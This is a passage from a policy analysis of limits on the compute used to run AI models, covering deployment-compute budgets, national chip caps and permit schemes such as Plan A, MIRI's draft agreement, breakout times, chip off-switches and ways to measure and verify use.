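The total is much less useful as a measure of how capable a model is. By the 3D rule, running a model trained on 30 trillion tokens would use more compute than training it did once the model had generated 90 trillion tokens. If one such model produced all 19 trillion tokens a day that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, it would reach that point in under five days. Any very popular model would soon cross a threshold of this kind, even if it were harmless, and a dangerous model with few users might never cross it.

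*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) separates the compute used for each request from the total for all users. Raising the compute for one request from 10¹¹ to 10¹⁴ FLOP may give a much better answer. Answering 1,000 times as many requests at 10¹¹ FLOP each raises the total by the same amount without improving the answers. Regulators would therefore need the figure per request for a rule about capability and the total for a deployment-compute budget. Ord also considers adding inference compute to the existing thresholds and expects this to cause "serious problems".

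Caputo raises several objections to his own plan. Cloud companies would have to learn something about what their customers were doing, which is more intrusive than watching for large training runs. The plan would also fail if a dangerous use needed no more compute than a safe one. Developers are also getting better at spreading a job across many sites, which makes it harder for any one cloud company to see the whole job.

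Some inference may move out of the cloud. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) favours including inference in any measure of a model's performance, because developers can trade it against training. But it also describes how developers can train a small model to imitate a large one and run the small model on privately owned hardware, where cloud companies would not see its use.

Caputo's count covers one model over its lifetime, so if it were capped, a company that reached the maximum could replace the model with a slightly retrained version and start again. A deployment-compute budget would avoid this by applying to everything a developer runs in a given period. Aguirre proposes requiring companies to report quarterly how much compute they use to train and operate their larger models. A regulator could add up each company's figures and cap the compute used to run models.

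## What limits have been proposed for countries?

The proposal closest to a national limit on computing power for running models is Plan A's system of tradable permits for AI chips and robots. The permits limit how much hardware a country has rather than how much it uses that hardware, and the limit for the United States in 2032 is over 100 times the whole world's AI compute today. A draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would stop large training runs everywhere but let people keep running existing models, with no limit on the total. The United States came closest to putting national limits into practice with an export rule that it issued in January 2025 and withdrew four months later.

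### Permits for chips and robots

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. The group calls the policies in this scenario Plan A and presents them as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, governments monitor data centres, companies publish all their AI research, and AI stays at about the level of the best human experts for several years in the mid-2030s.

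AI at that level could still change the economy very quickly, because AIs could design factories and robots could build them. The countries in the agreement therefore cap their production of robots and computing power. They also confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, which inspectors monitor much as they monitor data centres. In 2032, the American caps are 5 billion H100-equivalents and 80 million robots, or about one robot for every four people.

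Governments already use this method, known as cap-and-trade, to limit pollution. The government issues one permit for each unit it will allow and lets companies buy and sell the permits. The companies that expect to earn the most from another chip or robot will pay the most for a permit, so officials don't have to decide which uses deserve one. In Plan A, buyers want so many robots that a permit for one costs about $200,000.

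Governments auction the permits and use the proceeds to pay for a citizens' dividend, as Buteau explains in *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*. In 2032 the American dividend is $45,000 a person. This is plausible given the other numbers, because selling 80 million robot permits at $200,000 each would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 for each of 340 million Americans. Most people would come to depend on the dividend, because only 8 per cent of Americans in the scenario still have jobs by 2036–37, according to Rodriguez and Cox. The AI Futures Project's economic model projects that world GDP will grow about 200-fold during the 2030s, even with the caps.

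Capping robots also helps protect the agreement, because a country with hundreds of millions of robots could build new chip factories very fast if the agreement broke down.

The cap on compute would still allow a very large number of copies. By the earlier estimate, a million H100-equivalents can run between 240,000 and 1.2 million agents on the best models. Five billion H100-equivalents could therefore run 1.2 to 6 billion agents, or roughly 4 to 18 for every American. This is only a rough guide because models and software will change a lot by 2032, but the cap would do little to keep AIs from outnumbering people.

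Plan A mostly leaves ordinary consumer chips alone. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* discusses the risk that, in a booming economy, somebody could quietly collect consumer hardware equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's 2026 total. If production seemed likely to roughly double from its current level, Plan A suggests extending cap-and-trade to consumer chips, redesigning them so that they can't train AI, or both. Companies could then make unlimited numbers of the redesigned chips and would need permits only for the others.

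### How fast the caps would rise

Accounts of Plan A give different limits on growth. The scenario itself caps the growth of robot and compute production at fourfold a year, and this cap is in force by 2032. Rodriguez and Cox instead say that nations cap growth at one doubling a year. Their figure probably refers to the whole economy, because they mention it alongside the scenario's forecast that GDP will grow by about 85 per cent a year in 2032–33, which is nearly a doubling. The fourfold limit is the relevant one for chips.

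That limit, fourfold growth a year, is looser than today's trend. The world's computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 by Emberson's estimate, and 2.6-fold over the past year according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. Over three years, the limit would allow a 64-fold increase, compared with 36-fold at the first rate and 18-fold at the second. A limit of one doubling a year would allow only an eightfold increase, so it would slow the industry down.

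Plan A limits production, so it may be fairer to compare it with the new capacity that chipmakers sell each quarter. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that these sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. A fourfold limit would have slowed the industry's growth in 2023 but not since.

The limit for 2032 is also close to the current trend. Epoch AI put the world's total at around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026. But *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 12 million H100-equivalents in very large data centres were about 27 per cent of the total in July, which implies a total of 44 million. Two months of growth can't explain the difference, so at least one of these figures must be very inaccurate. About 72 per cent of the compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United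 States, which would give it between 14 and 32 million H100-equivalents. To reach the limit of 5 billion in 2032, American capacity would have to grow 2.3- to 2.7-fold a year, which is about as fast as it is growing now.

The permits therefore matter only if AI and robots make chip production grow much faster than it does today, which the scenario assumes will happen. If production kept growing 2.5-fold a year, companies would have no reason to pay for compute permits, and that part of the dividend would disappear.

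### A halt that leaves existing models running

MIRI, a research institute that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft agreement in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition of countries that would restrict new training runs according to their size:

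- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the coalition would prohibit them.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would need its approval, and inspectors would monitor the work.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers could train models freely.

The upper threshold is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The developer in the earlier examples, with 100,000 H100s, would reach the upper threshold in three and a half hours.

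The agreement would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than about 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 8-bit precision and 40 per cent utilisation, they would take about two and a half years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so a developer could hardly use one small cluster for a prohibited training run. But they would pass 10²² FLOP in nine days, so somebody could secretly carry out a run that needs approval.

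This rule limits how many chips people can keep together in one unmonitored place, but it does not limit how many a country can have. Inside monitored facilities, companies could use any number of chips to run existing models, including models that took far more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The coalition would track newly made chips to prevent smuggling.

Scher and colleagues do not propose a limit on the total computing power used to run models because their goal is narrow. They want to prevent superintelligence, which they think would come from larger training runs and better algorithms. They also list dangers from AI that remains a tool, including mass unemployment, cyberattacks and oppressive governments, but think humanity could probably survive those. A halt that preserves current uses would also burden the public much less than one that shuts down all AI.

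The number of copies might even rise, because companies could serve customers with the chips freed by stopping large training runs and most frontier research. OpenAI, for example, could more than double its copies this way, as explained earlier. The agreement restricts research that could lead to superintelligence, so companies couldn't legally use the extra copies to develop better models. It would do much less to prevent attacks in bulk or to stop a ruler from replacing officials with AI.

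How serious this is depends on which models exist when the agreement begins. Scher and colleagues thought their plan would work technically if governments adopted it in 2025, but warned that further progress in AI would make it less effective. An agreement signed now would let people use models as capable as OpenAI's current research agents without limit, except for restricted research.

Both MIRI's agreement and Plan A depend on governments being very worried about superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, so neither country has much reason to go first.

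### Chip allocations by one exporter

The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, did set limits for individual countries. It was an American export rule, not an agreement, and it divided the world into three groups:

- The United States and 18 close allies, such as Japan and the United Kingdom, faced no national limit.
- Most other countries, including India, Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, each had an allocation equivalent to about 50,000 H100s.
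- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically no advanced chips.

The allocation covered 2025 to 2027 as a whole, so Caputo's figure of 50,000 chips a year, quoted earlier, is too high. A country could double its allocation by signing a security agreement with the United States, and orders of up to about 1,700 H100s didn't count towards the limit. A company in the middle group that met strict security standards could apply to buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 chips over two years.

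The framework's main aim was to keep the most advanced training in the United States and countries it trusted. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) explains that the largest American cloud companies would have had to keep at least half of their computing capacity at home. The administration also wanted other countries to build their AI industries on American technology, under American security rules, before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains that doing both was difficult because the United States wanted to stop foreign buyers from passing chips on to China, but demand for compute was growing too fast for American companies to build everything at home.

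An allocation of 50,000 H100s would have limited a country's use of AI as well as its training. At the throughput Epoch AI estimated for GPT-5, that many chips could run about 2.3 million copies at 10 tokens a second, or perhaps 12,000 to 60,000 more demanding agents. The framework was a way to keep a lead over other countries, and it would not have limited the world's total computing power, since the United States and its allies could have kept buying as many chips as they liked.

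The Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect, arguing that it would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Nobody therefore knows whether the quotas would have worked, but experience with the outright ban on sales to China is not encouraging. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, that could power about a million H100s, or 20 times what the framework would have allocated to India. The United States has since tightened its export rules again, and more bills are on the way.

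### Limits on ships and limits on fleets

Countries have previously had to choose between limiting each unit and limiting the total. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy capped the total tonnage of each navy's battleships. For cruisers, which are smaller and faster, they limited each ship to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could build.

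Navies then raced to build cruisers of almost exactly the maximum size, 10,000 tons, many of them larger than the cruisers they already had. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to stop the race, largely because Britain wanted many small cruisers and the United States wanted fewer large ones. In the London Naval Treaty of 1930, the two countries and Japan agreed to limit their total cruiser tonnage to about 339,000 tons for Britain, 323,500 for the United States and 209,000 for Japan. France and Italy did not accept such limits.

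A training cap resembles the 1922 rule for cruisers, because developers can still compete by running more copies of the largest model allowed.

The comparison with the London naval treaty fails in several ways, though. A cruiser took years to build in a shipyard that foreign spies could watch, while a company can start another thousand copies of a model in minutes. Tonnage was also a fairly steady measure of a ship's strength, whereas a fixed compute limit would allow more AI work as software improved. The treaty limited how many ships a navy had, not how often they sailed, so it is closer to a limit on a country's stock of chips than to a limit on the computing power used to run models.

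The biggest difference between naval limits and compute limits is probably financial. Governments saved money by agreeing to build fewer cruisers, but AI chips earn money for their owners, so a country that accepts a limit on them gives up income as well as power. A treaty on compute might therefore be harder to reach than the naval treaties were, and even their limits on totals lasted only until 1936, two years after Japan gave notice that it would withdraw.

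### Dividing the total between countries

If governments agreed on a worldwide total, they would still have to divide it among countries, and the obvious methods give very different shares. The table uses approximate 2025 figures for population and GDP, and Epoch AI's figures for where new compute has gone since 2022.

| Basis for shares | United States | China | American share for each unit of China's |
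|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 4% | 17% | 0.24 |
| GDP, adjusted for local prices | 15% | 20% | 0.75 |
| GDP at market exchange rates | 26% | 17% | 1.5 |
| Existing compute | 72% | 10% | 7 |

Dividing computing power equally per person seems fair, and would give India the largest share of any country. The United States could keep all its present chips only if the world's total computing power grew to about 17 times what it is now. At today's total, it would have to switch most of them off, and an American government would be unlikely to agree to that.

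Shares based on GDP fall between the extremes. China and the United States would argue about which measure of GDP to use, since one puts China ahead and the other the United States. AI may also raise GDP, in which case a country with a large share of compute would get an even larger share the next time governments recalculated.

The easiest approach is to base each country's share on the chips it already has, because no country has to give any up. The naval powers did roughly this in 1922, when Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States each had. Many Japanese officers resented that ratio, which contributed to Japan's later withdrawal. China would have a similar grievance about chips, because even its largest projects are much smaller than America's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of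 the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If governments expected shares to follow existing stocks, they would also have a reason to buy as many chips as possible before the agreement began.

The effect of a limit would also depend on the unit used to measure computing power. The Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 reports that China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 per cent of the computing power, because it relies on slower chips. In Emberson's data, an H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, counts as about 0.15 of an H100. That ratio is right for arithmetic speed, but an H20 has more memory than an H100, and memory often limits how many copies of a model can run. Counting H100-equivalents in a treaty would therefore understate how many copies China could run on its H20s.

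China has around two million industrial robots, roughly five times as many as the United States. If shares were based on existing stocks, the United States would be allowed more chips and China more robots, so a deal that covered both might be easier to reach than a deal on either one. The countries would have to agree on what counts as a robot. A humanoid machine clearly does, but a self-driving lorry or an automated crane might not.

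If the limit on total computing power grows, governments can let countries keep their existing chips and negotiate only over new ones. If the limit quadrupled each year and the world reached it, three-quarters of the chips in the second year would be new. If countries divided those new chips by population, the American share of the total would fall from 72 to 21 per cent within a year, while China's would rise from 10 to 15. If the limit only doubled each year, the United States would still have 38 per cent after the first year. A starting advantage is therefore worth less under a faster-growing limit, so the United States might well prefer a slower-growing one.

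Governments could avoid choosing a formula by auctioning the world's permits. American companies would probably buy most of them, as they buy most of the chips today. Poorer countries would gain only if they received some of the proceeds.

One compromise would be to give each country permits according to its population and let it sell the ones it didn't need. India would start with about 18 per cent of the world's permits and could sell many of them to American cloud companies. The chips would then go to the companies that valued them most, and the money would go to countries with large populations. Trading might work less well for compute than for an ordinary commercial good, because a government that sees compute as a source of military power may refuse to sell permits to a rival at any price, or buy them just to keep a rival from getting them.

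Permits also encourage companies to get more out of each chip, which is why Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose a permit system in *AI Cap-and-Trade*. They argue that the race to use ever more computing power has shut out academics and small companies and harmed the environment, and that a market could reward efficiency instead. But more efficient software would also have a safety drawback, since it would let a country run more copies of a model under the same cap.

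Whatever method governments chose, powerful countries would have the most say. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A for this in its rule on dangerous training methods, which countries ban if a majority "weighted by bargaining clout" considers them unsafe. The essay argues that this is less a deal than a way for strong countries to make well-informed use of their power. The same objection would apply to permits if countries bargained over how to divide them. The United States and China could give themselves generous shares, and smaller countries would have to accept what was left or stay outside the agreement.

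## How does a budget relate to a limit on a country's chips?

A limit on a country's chips also limits how much it can use AI. A deployment-compute budget can restrict use further while letting the country keep all its hardware. This difference matters most if an agreement breaks down, because a country with idle chips could exceed its budget within days, while one at its chip limit would first have to buy or make more chips.

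### From chips to yearly use

As in the first section, multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, their utilisation and the seconds in a year gives the most that a country's chips can compute in that time. Consider a country with one million H100-equivalents. At 16-bit precision, each has a top speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A year has about 3.2×10⁷ seconds, so at 30 per cent utilisation the chips perform

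10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 3.2×10⁷ ≈ 10²⁸ FLOP

A budget of a third of that, or 3.3×10²⁷ FLOP a year, would leave two-thirds of the capacity idle if the agreement also limited training. If it didn't, companies would probably use the spare chips to train better models. The spare capacity is enough for more than 60 training runs a year of 10²⁶ FLOP each.

A limit of 333,000 chips would allow as much inference as the budget without leaving 667,000 chips idle. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, those idle chips would cost about $21 billion, so companies that expected the budget to stay low would buy fewer chips.

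A budget is easier to change than a country's stock of chips, though. If AI turned out to be safer than expected, a regulator could triple the budget overnight, but a chip stock growing 2.6-fold a year, as the world's did over the past year, would take about 14 months to triple.

### Breakout time

A breakout happens when a country leaves an agreement and quickly puts its idle or permitted chips to forbidden use. Many AI chips can both train and run models. The million chips perform 3×10²⁰ FLOP/s in total, so they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about four days. The idle chips alone could complete it in about six days, without the country cutting off any customers.

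A country with 333,000 chips, all of them serving customers, would need about 12 days for a breakout and would have to interrupt every service. The larger fleet under a budget and the smaller fleet without one can run the same number of copies, but a breakout with the larger fleet would be three times as fast and easier to hide. The United States, with 14 to 32 million H100-equivalents by the estimates given earlier, would need three to seven hours.

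These times are minimums. The chips may be in many data centres without fast links between them, and some steps in training have to wait for earlier ones. Engineers also have to prepare the data and code, although a government planning a breakout could have them do this in advance. A country that only wanted to run more copies could skip training and load an existing model onto the idle chips, which would triple its number of copies, probably within hours.

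The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran addressed a similar problem by limiting both equipment and its use. Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and accepted limits on how far it could enrich uranium and how much it could keep. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb, instead of two or three months. Other countries could notice and respond within a year, but they may not be able to within four days.

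### Chips that can only run models

A breakout would take longer if the permitted chips were bad at training. When thousands of chips train a model together, they have to keep combining their changes to its parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters, each round of changes is about two terabytes. A chip that serves customers mostly exchanges text with the outside world, and a million tokens take up only about four megabytes. Chips designed for inference can therefore have slower links between large groups of chips, and can also use less precise arithmetic.

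Nvidia's H20, with its slow arithmetic and large memory, comes fairly close to this. An H20 runs at 0.15 times the speed of an H100, so a million H20s would take about 26 days to complete the same training run.

But a country restricted to chips like these could still do harm. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* criticises American export controls for concentrating on training when inference is becoming central to what AI can do. Inference chips could also do much of the computation for reinforcement learning. And the restriction would not prevent a sudden increase in the number of copies of a model being run.

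Another approach is to restrict ordinary chips to inference. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) suggests enforcing compute caps by physically limiting the links between chips. A group of chips large enough to run a model could exchange data quickly, but its links to other groups would be too slow for a large training run. The limits would work less well if developers found ways to train models over slow connections.

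Inspectors could instead attach taps to a data centre's network cables. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes taps that record samples of the traffic. Inspectors could use these samples to tell inference from training and to check that the data centre runs only approved models. *Executive summary*, an outline of Plan A, expects something like this to enforce the plan's initial pause in training. The technology is not ready yet. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists several unsolved engineering problems, including whether the signal would need amplifying after a tap splits it, and recommends starting with a demonstration that converts existing hardware to inference-only use.

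A tap can warn other countries about a breakout but can't stop one. A device that blocks fast links would delay a breakout only until the owner rewired the building. Restrictions inside the chips would probably last longer.

### Four combinations of limits

Suppose the country with a million H100-equivalents can increase its stock 2.6-fold a year unless an agreement prevents it. After three years, it could have 17.6 million. The table compares outcomes with and without a limit of one million chips and a budget of 3.3×10²⁷ FLOP a year.

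| Limits | What they restrain | What is easy to check | What is possible after three years if the country breaks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Nothing | Nothing to check | The country can already do a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about 5 hours |
| Chips only | Training and inference combined | The number of chips in known data centres | A 10²⁶ FLOP run in 4 days, but few extra copies |
| Budget only | Inference | Little without records of use | A 10²⁶ FLOP run in about 5 hours, or 50 times as many copies |
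| Both | Inference, and the total stock | The number of chips, which helps inspectors check records of use | A 10²⁶ FLOP run in 4 days, or 3 times as many copies |

MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, has neither of these limits, so a country that left it after a few years would keep every chip it had accumulated.

Under a chip limit alone, a country that already uses all its chips can do more training or run more copies of its models, but not both at once. A chip limit is also the simplest limit to check, because inspectors only need to count chips.

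A budget without a limit on chips restrains the number of copies for as long as the country obeys it, but the danger of a breakout grows as the country adds chips. Companies have little reason to buy chips that must stay idle, so the stock might grow much less than the table assumes. But a government that wanted a military reserve could still pay for one, and chips can accumulate quickly. Epoch AI reports that Google's partner Broadcom doubled its shipments of TPU chips in a single quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

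Checking a budget is harder than counting chips, but it may be feasible. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that inspectors can verify, now or in the near future, the amount of compute and its split between training and inference. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is slightly more cautious, finding that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements but that others would need major investment in new equipment. It predicts that, with serious effort, governments will be able to verify rules on both development and deployment in data centres within a few years.

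Having both limits also helps inspectors, who can use the chip count to work out how much computing to expect. If a country with a million chips reports using 3.3×10²⁷ FLOP in a year, two-thirds of its capacity should be idle, and inspectors can check this in person. They could also seal the idle chips in storage, so that the country would need weeks to reinstall them.

Neither limit works on chips that inspectors don't know about. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's total compute. If one project controlled that many chips, it could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about six days.

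### When chips and use are in different countries

Companies can rent chips in other countries, so a country's stock of chips may be a poor guide to how much AI it uses. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* therefore counts both the chips inside China and those it can use elsewhere.

Suppose an American cloud company puts 300,000 chips in Malaysia and rents them to a Chinese developer. A treaty could count the chips towards Malaysia's limit because of where they are, America's because of who owns them, or China's because of who uses them. To limit the number of copies working for Chinese companies, it should count the chips as China's. But they would be of little use to China in a breakout, because the American company could cut off its customer. Malaysia's government, by contrast, could seize the building. A treaty might therefore do best to count chips by location for a chip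 limit and by user for a budget.

Ownership is probably the least useful basis for a limit. Epoch AI finds that cloud companies own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so a limit on the chips that AI developers own would barely affect either company. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, five American companies own over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, and Google alone owns about a quarter.

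Budgets for the leading developers would also cover much less than national chip limits would. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that the world had more than 15 million, so budgets for these three companies would have left at least 70 per cent of the total uncovered. Much of the uncovered computing power was doing less advanced work, but its owners could have rented it to a developer later.

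CSIS expects American cloud companies to keep building data centres abroad, wherever power is cheap and governments offer good terms. A small country that hosts them could reach its chip limit even if its own people hardly used AI. Its government would then have to turn away foreign investors or ask for a larger allowance. Under a budget that counts computing by the user's country, it could host the chips without using up its own allowance.

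### Newer chips and better software

A limit on the number of chips would soon become outdated, because companies could replace each old chip with a faster one. Nvidia's B300, which now accounts for most of the computing capacity the company sells, is more than twice as fast as an H100. Measuring a country's chips in H100-equivalents solves most of this problem, but doesn't account for differences in memory.

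Governments might prefer to limit electricity, because a large power supply is hard to hide. But a fixed limit on electricity would allow more computation over time. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that computing speed per watt has risen 1.34-fold a year, almost entirely because of more efficient chips. At that rate, a data centre with a fixed power supply could do 2.4 times as much computation after three years.

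A treaty should also require a country to destroy the chips it replaces or keep counting them. The Institute for Progress finds that chips have stayed in use for training leading models for about four years, even after newer generations came out. If a country could store replaced chips without counting them, it would build up a large reserve for a breakout.

Some software improvements loosen only a chip limit, while others also loosen a FLOP budget. If engineers raise utilisation from 10 to 30 per cent, a million chips can perform three times as much computation. A country under a chip limit can then run three times as many copies of a model, but a country under a FLOP budget can run no more than before. If engineers instead find a way to run an equally good model with a third of the FLOP per token, the number of copies can triple under either limit.

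Over the past year, capacity for running AI agents grew about 1.8 times as much as compute did. If all the difference came from each agent needing less computation, a government would have to cut the budget by about 43 per cent a year to keep the number of agents constant. If it came from higher utilisation, the budget could stay the same, but the chip limit would have to fall by that percentage.

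### Data centres that a rival can destroy

The national caps in the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* would still allow chip stocks to grow enormously. To deal with the risk of a breakout, the United States and China deliberately enter "a regime of mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country can destroy the other's new data centres if the agreement fails.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains that the chips are dangerous because more compute would make an intelligence explosion faster. Under Plan A, the world's compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so a 100-fold increase makes it 25 times as fast and a 10,000-fold increase about 600 times. An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year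 in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that these times are too short. If researchers have to wait a week for an experiment's result, more compute won't shorten the wait. This objection is fairly strong against the one-day figure, but a breakout that took two months instead of two weeks would still be much faster than one from the 2030 stock.

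Kokotajlo describes how to make the chips destructible in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the podcast interview quoted earlier. American chips could stop working unless they regularly received a code from China, and Chinese chips could need a code from the United States. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, had already proposed chips that need an operating licence, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes circuits for this purpose that manufacturers could make with standard components.

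Either country might worry that the other had found a way round the codes, so Kokotajlo also suggests building new data centres within the rival's reach, with the United States building in Mongolia and China in Canada. If the agreement failed, each country could seize the other's data centres, and the staff would probably destroy the chips to keep the enemy from getting them. Kokotajlo thinks seizing these data centres would be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at ones near Washington. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had earlier proposed a similar form of deterrence, in which states sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world with AI, and Plan A is designed to make sabotage easy.

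Canada and Mongolia might refuse to host the data centres. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* criticises the plan for treating them as convenient places rather than countries with their own interests. Kokotajlo replies that other countries could take their place, and that hosts would gain money and influence over AI. That influence would complicate the plan, because a host could threaten to seize the data centres for its own reasons.

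Forethought has more serious doubts about whether destruction would happen in time. If an intelligence explosion takes two weeks, detecting it a few days late could mean the data centres are destroyed too late. The country breaking out could also copy its best models and algorithms to another site before it lost its data centres, or secretly disable the off-switches in advance. Plan A's main protection against late detection is to have companies publish logs of their research as it happens. Provided the logs were genuine, rivals and the public could notice a dangerous project sooner than monthly inspectors would.

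Even with good evidence of a breakout, a government might decide not to act. Nuclear deterrence discourages each side from attacking first, because the other would strike back. Under Plan A, the same fear of retaliation would discourage a government from punishing the breakout, because its country would lose its own data centres too. Forethought adds that the threat would have to cover chip factories and robots as well, because the other country could otherwise rebuild quickly, so carrying it out would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

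Kokotajlo accepts that destroying data centres would be hugely costly and thinks it should be, so that nobody does it over a trade dispute. He also concedes that if a breakout seemed only somewhat dangerous, other countries might let it go ahead. Forethought suggests letting AI systems bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then wreck the world economy before anyone could check it.

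False alarms are a concern because an intelligence explosion would give no sign as clear as a missile on a radar screen. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree. It adds that a country might destroy the data centres for other reasons, such as its own economy depending on them less than its rival's did.

Destroying all unprotected chips would affect countries unequally. Each country would keep some chips in protected storage, roughly in proportion to its share of the world's compute before the agreement. By Forethought's figures, the United States would have 35 per cent of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20 per cent, but the United States would hold 80 per cent of the protected chips and China 8 per cent. The destruction would raise America's advantage over China from less than 2:1 to 10:1, so China would have more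 reason than the United States to hold back.

Forethought leans instead towards stopping the production of more chips and letting AI improve slowly through better software. A country that broke out of the agreement would then have to build factories and data centres before it could compute much more than it already did. Governments could also allow more chips later if this seemed safe, whereas they would find it very hard to destroy valuable existing chips.

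Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative but worries that nobody can undo the discovery of a better algorithm. He also thinks that new kinds of AI are riskier than more copies of familiar ones, and that extra chips would let developers use safer methods that need ten times as much compute. If he is right about the risk, a large chip stock is less dangerous while an agreement lasts, but it would still speed up a race if the agreement failed.

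## How would use be measured and checked?

A regulator could measure the use of AI in large, known data centres fairly well by recording how long each chip works and converting the hours into FLOP. It would be harder to account for efficiency gains, because each FLOP does more useful AI work every year and a fixed budget therefore allows more of that work over time. It would also be harder to find every chip, and a budget can't limit the ones that the regulator doesn't know about.

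### Choosing a unit

| Unit | Advantage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | Applies to every model and chip | Better software |
| Chip-hours | Data centres already record them for billing | How hard each chip works |
| Tokens | Developers already charge customers by the token | The size of the model |
| Copies | Closest to what a budget is meant to limit | The speed and size of each copy |
| Electricity | Hard to hide | The efficiency of chips and software |

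A token from a trillion-parameter model takes ten times as much compute as one from a 100-billion-parameter model, so a token budget would push developers towards larger models. Token counts are also a poor guide to how many chips a company is using. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* reports that Google had about 3 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 and processed 480 trillion text tokens a month. That is about 61 tokens a second for each H100-equivalent, compared with 460 in Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's inference chips. Google uses its chips for much besides text, and a count of text tokens leaves that work out.

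A regulator that counts copies has to decide how to treat idle time. An agent may spend most of the day waiting for a slow program to finish. If the regulator counts it for the whole day, its developer will shut it down while it waits and restart it afterward, which lowers the count without reducing the work.

Electricity limits would affect countries unequally. *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025), by the Stanford laboratory Hazy Research, treats a country's AI capacity as depending on both its power supply and its "intelligence per watt". The laboratory expects China, which lacks access to the most efficient chips, to install huge numbers of less efficient ones and power them from its fast-growing grid. Under equal electricity limits, China could therefore run less AI than the United States.

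FLOP is probably the best unit for the law, because it covers large and small models on the same terms. But a regulator can't watch individual operations, so it would have to calculate FLOP from records of chip-hours or tokens.

### From chip-hours to FLOP

At 8-bit precision, an H100 working at top speed performs 7.2×10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that real performance is far lower. At 10 per cent utilisation, which is within Epoch AI's range for inference, the chip performs 7.2×10¹⁷ FLOP an hour. At that rate, a budget of 10²⁶ FLOP a year equals 139 million H100-hours, or about 16,000 H100s working all year.

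If the regulator fixes that conversion rate, a developer that raises its utilisation from 10 to 30 per cent can run three times as many copies with the same amount counted against its limit. Measuring each developer's actual utilisation would prevent this, but the regulator would need much closer access to the developer's systems.

A fixed rate has the advantage of counting faster copies more heavily, since they take more chip time per token but about the same number of operations. If the double price of Anthropic's fast mode reflects chip time, a fast copy would use twice as much of a chip-hour budget per token as a normal copy, while a budget based on actual FLOP would count both about the same. A regulator worried about very fast copies might therefore prefer chip-hours.

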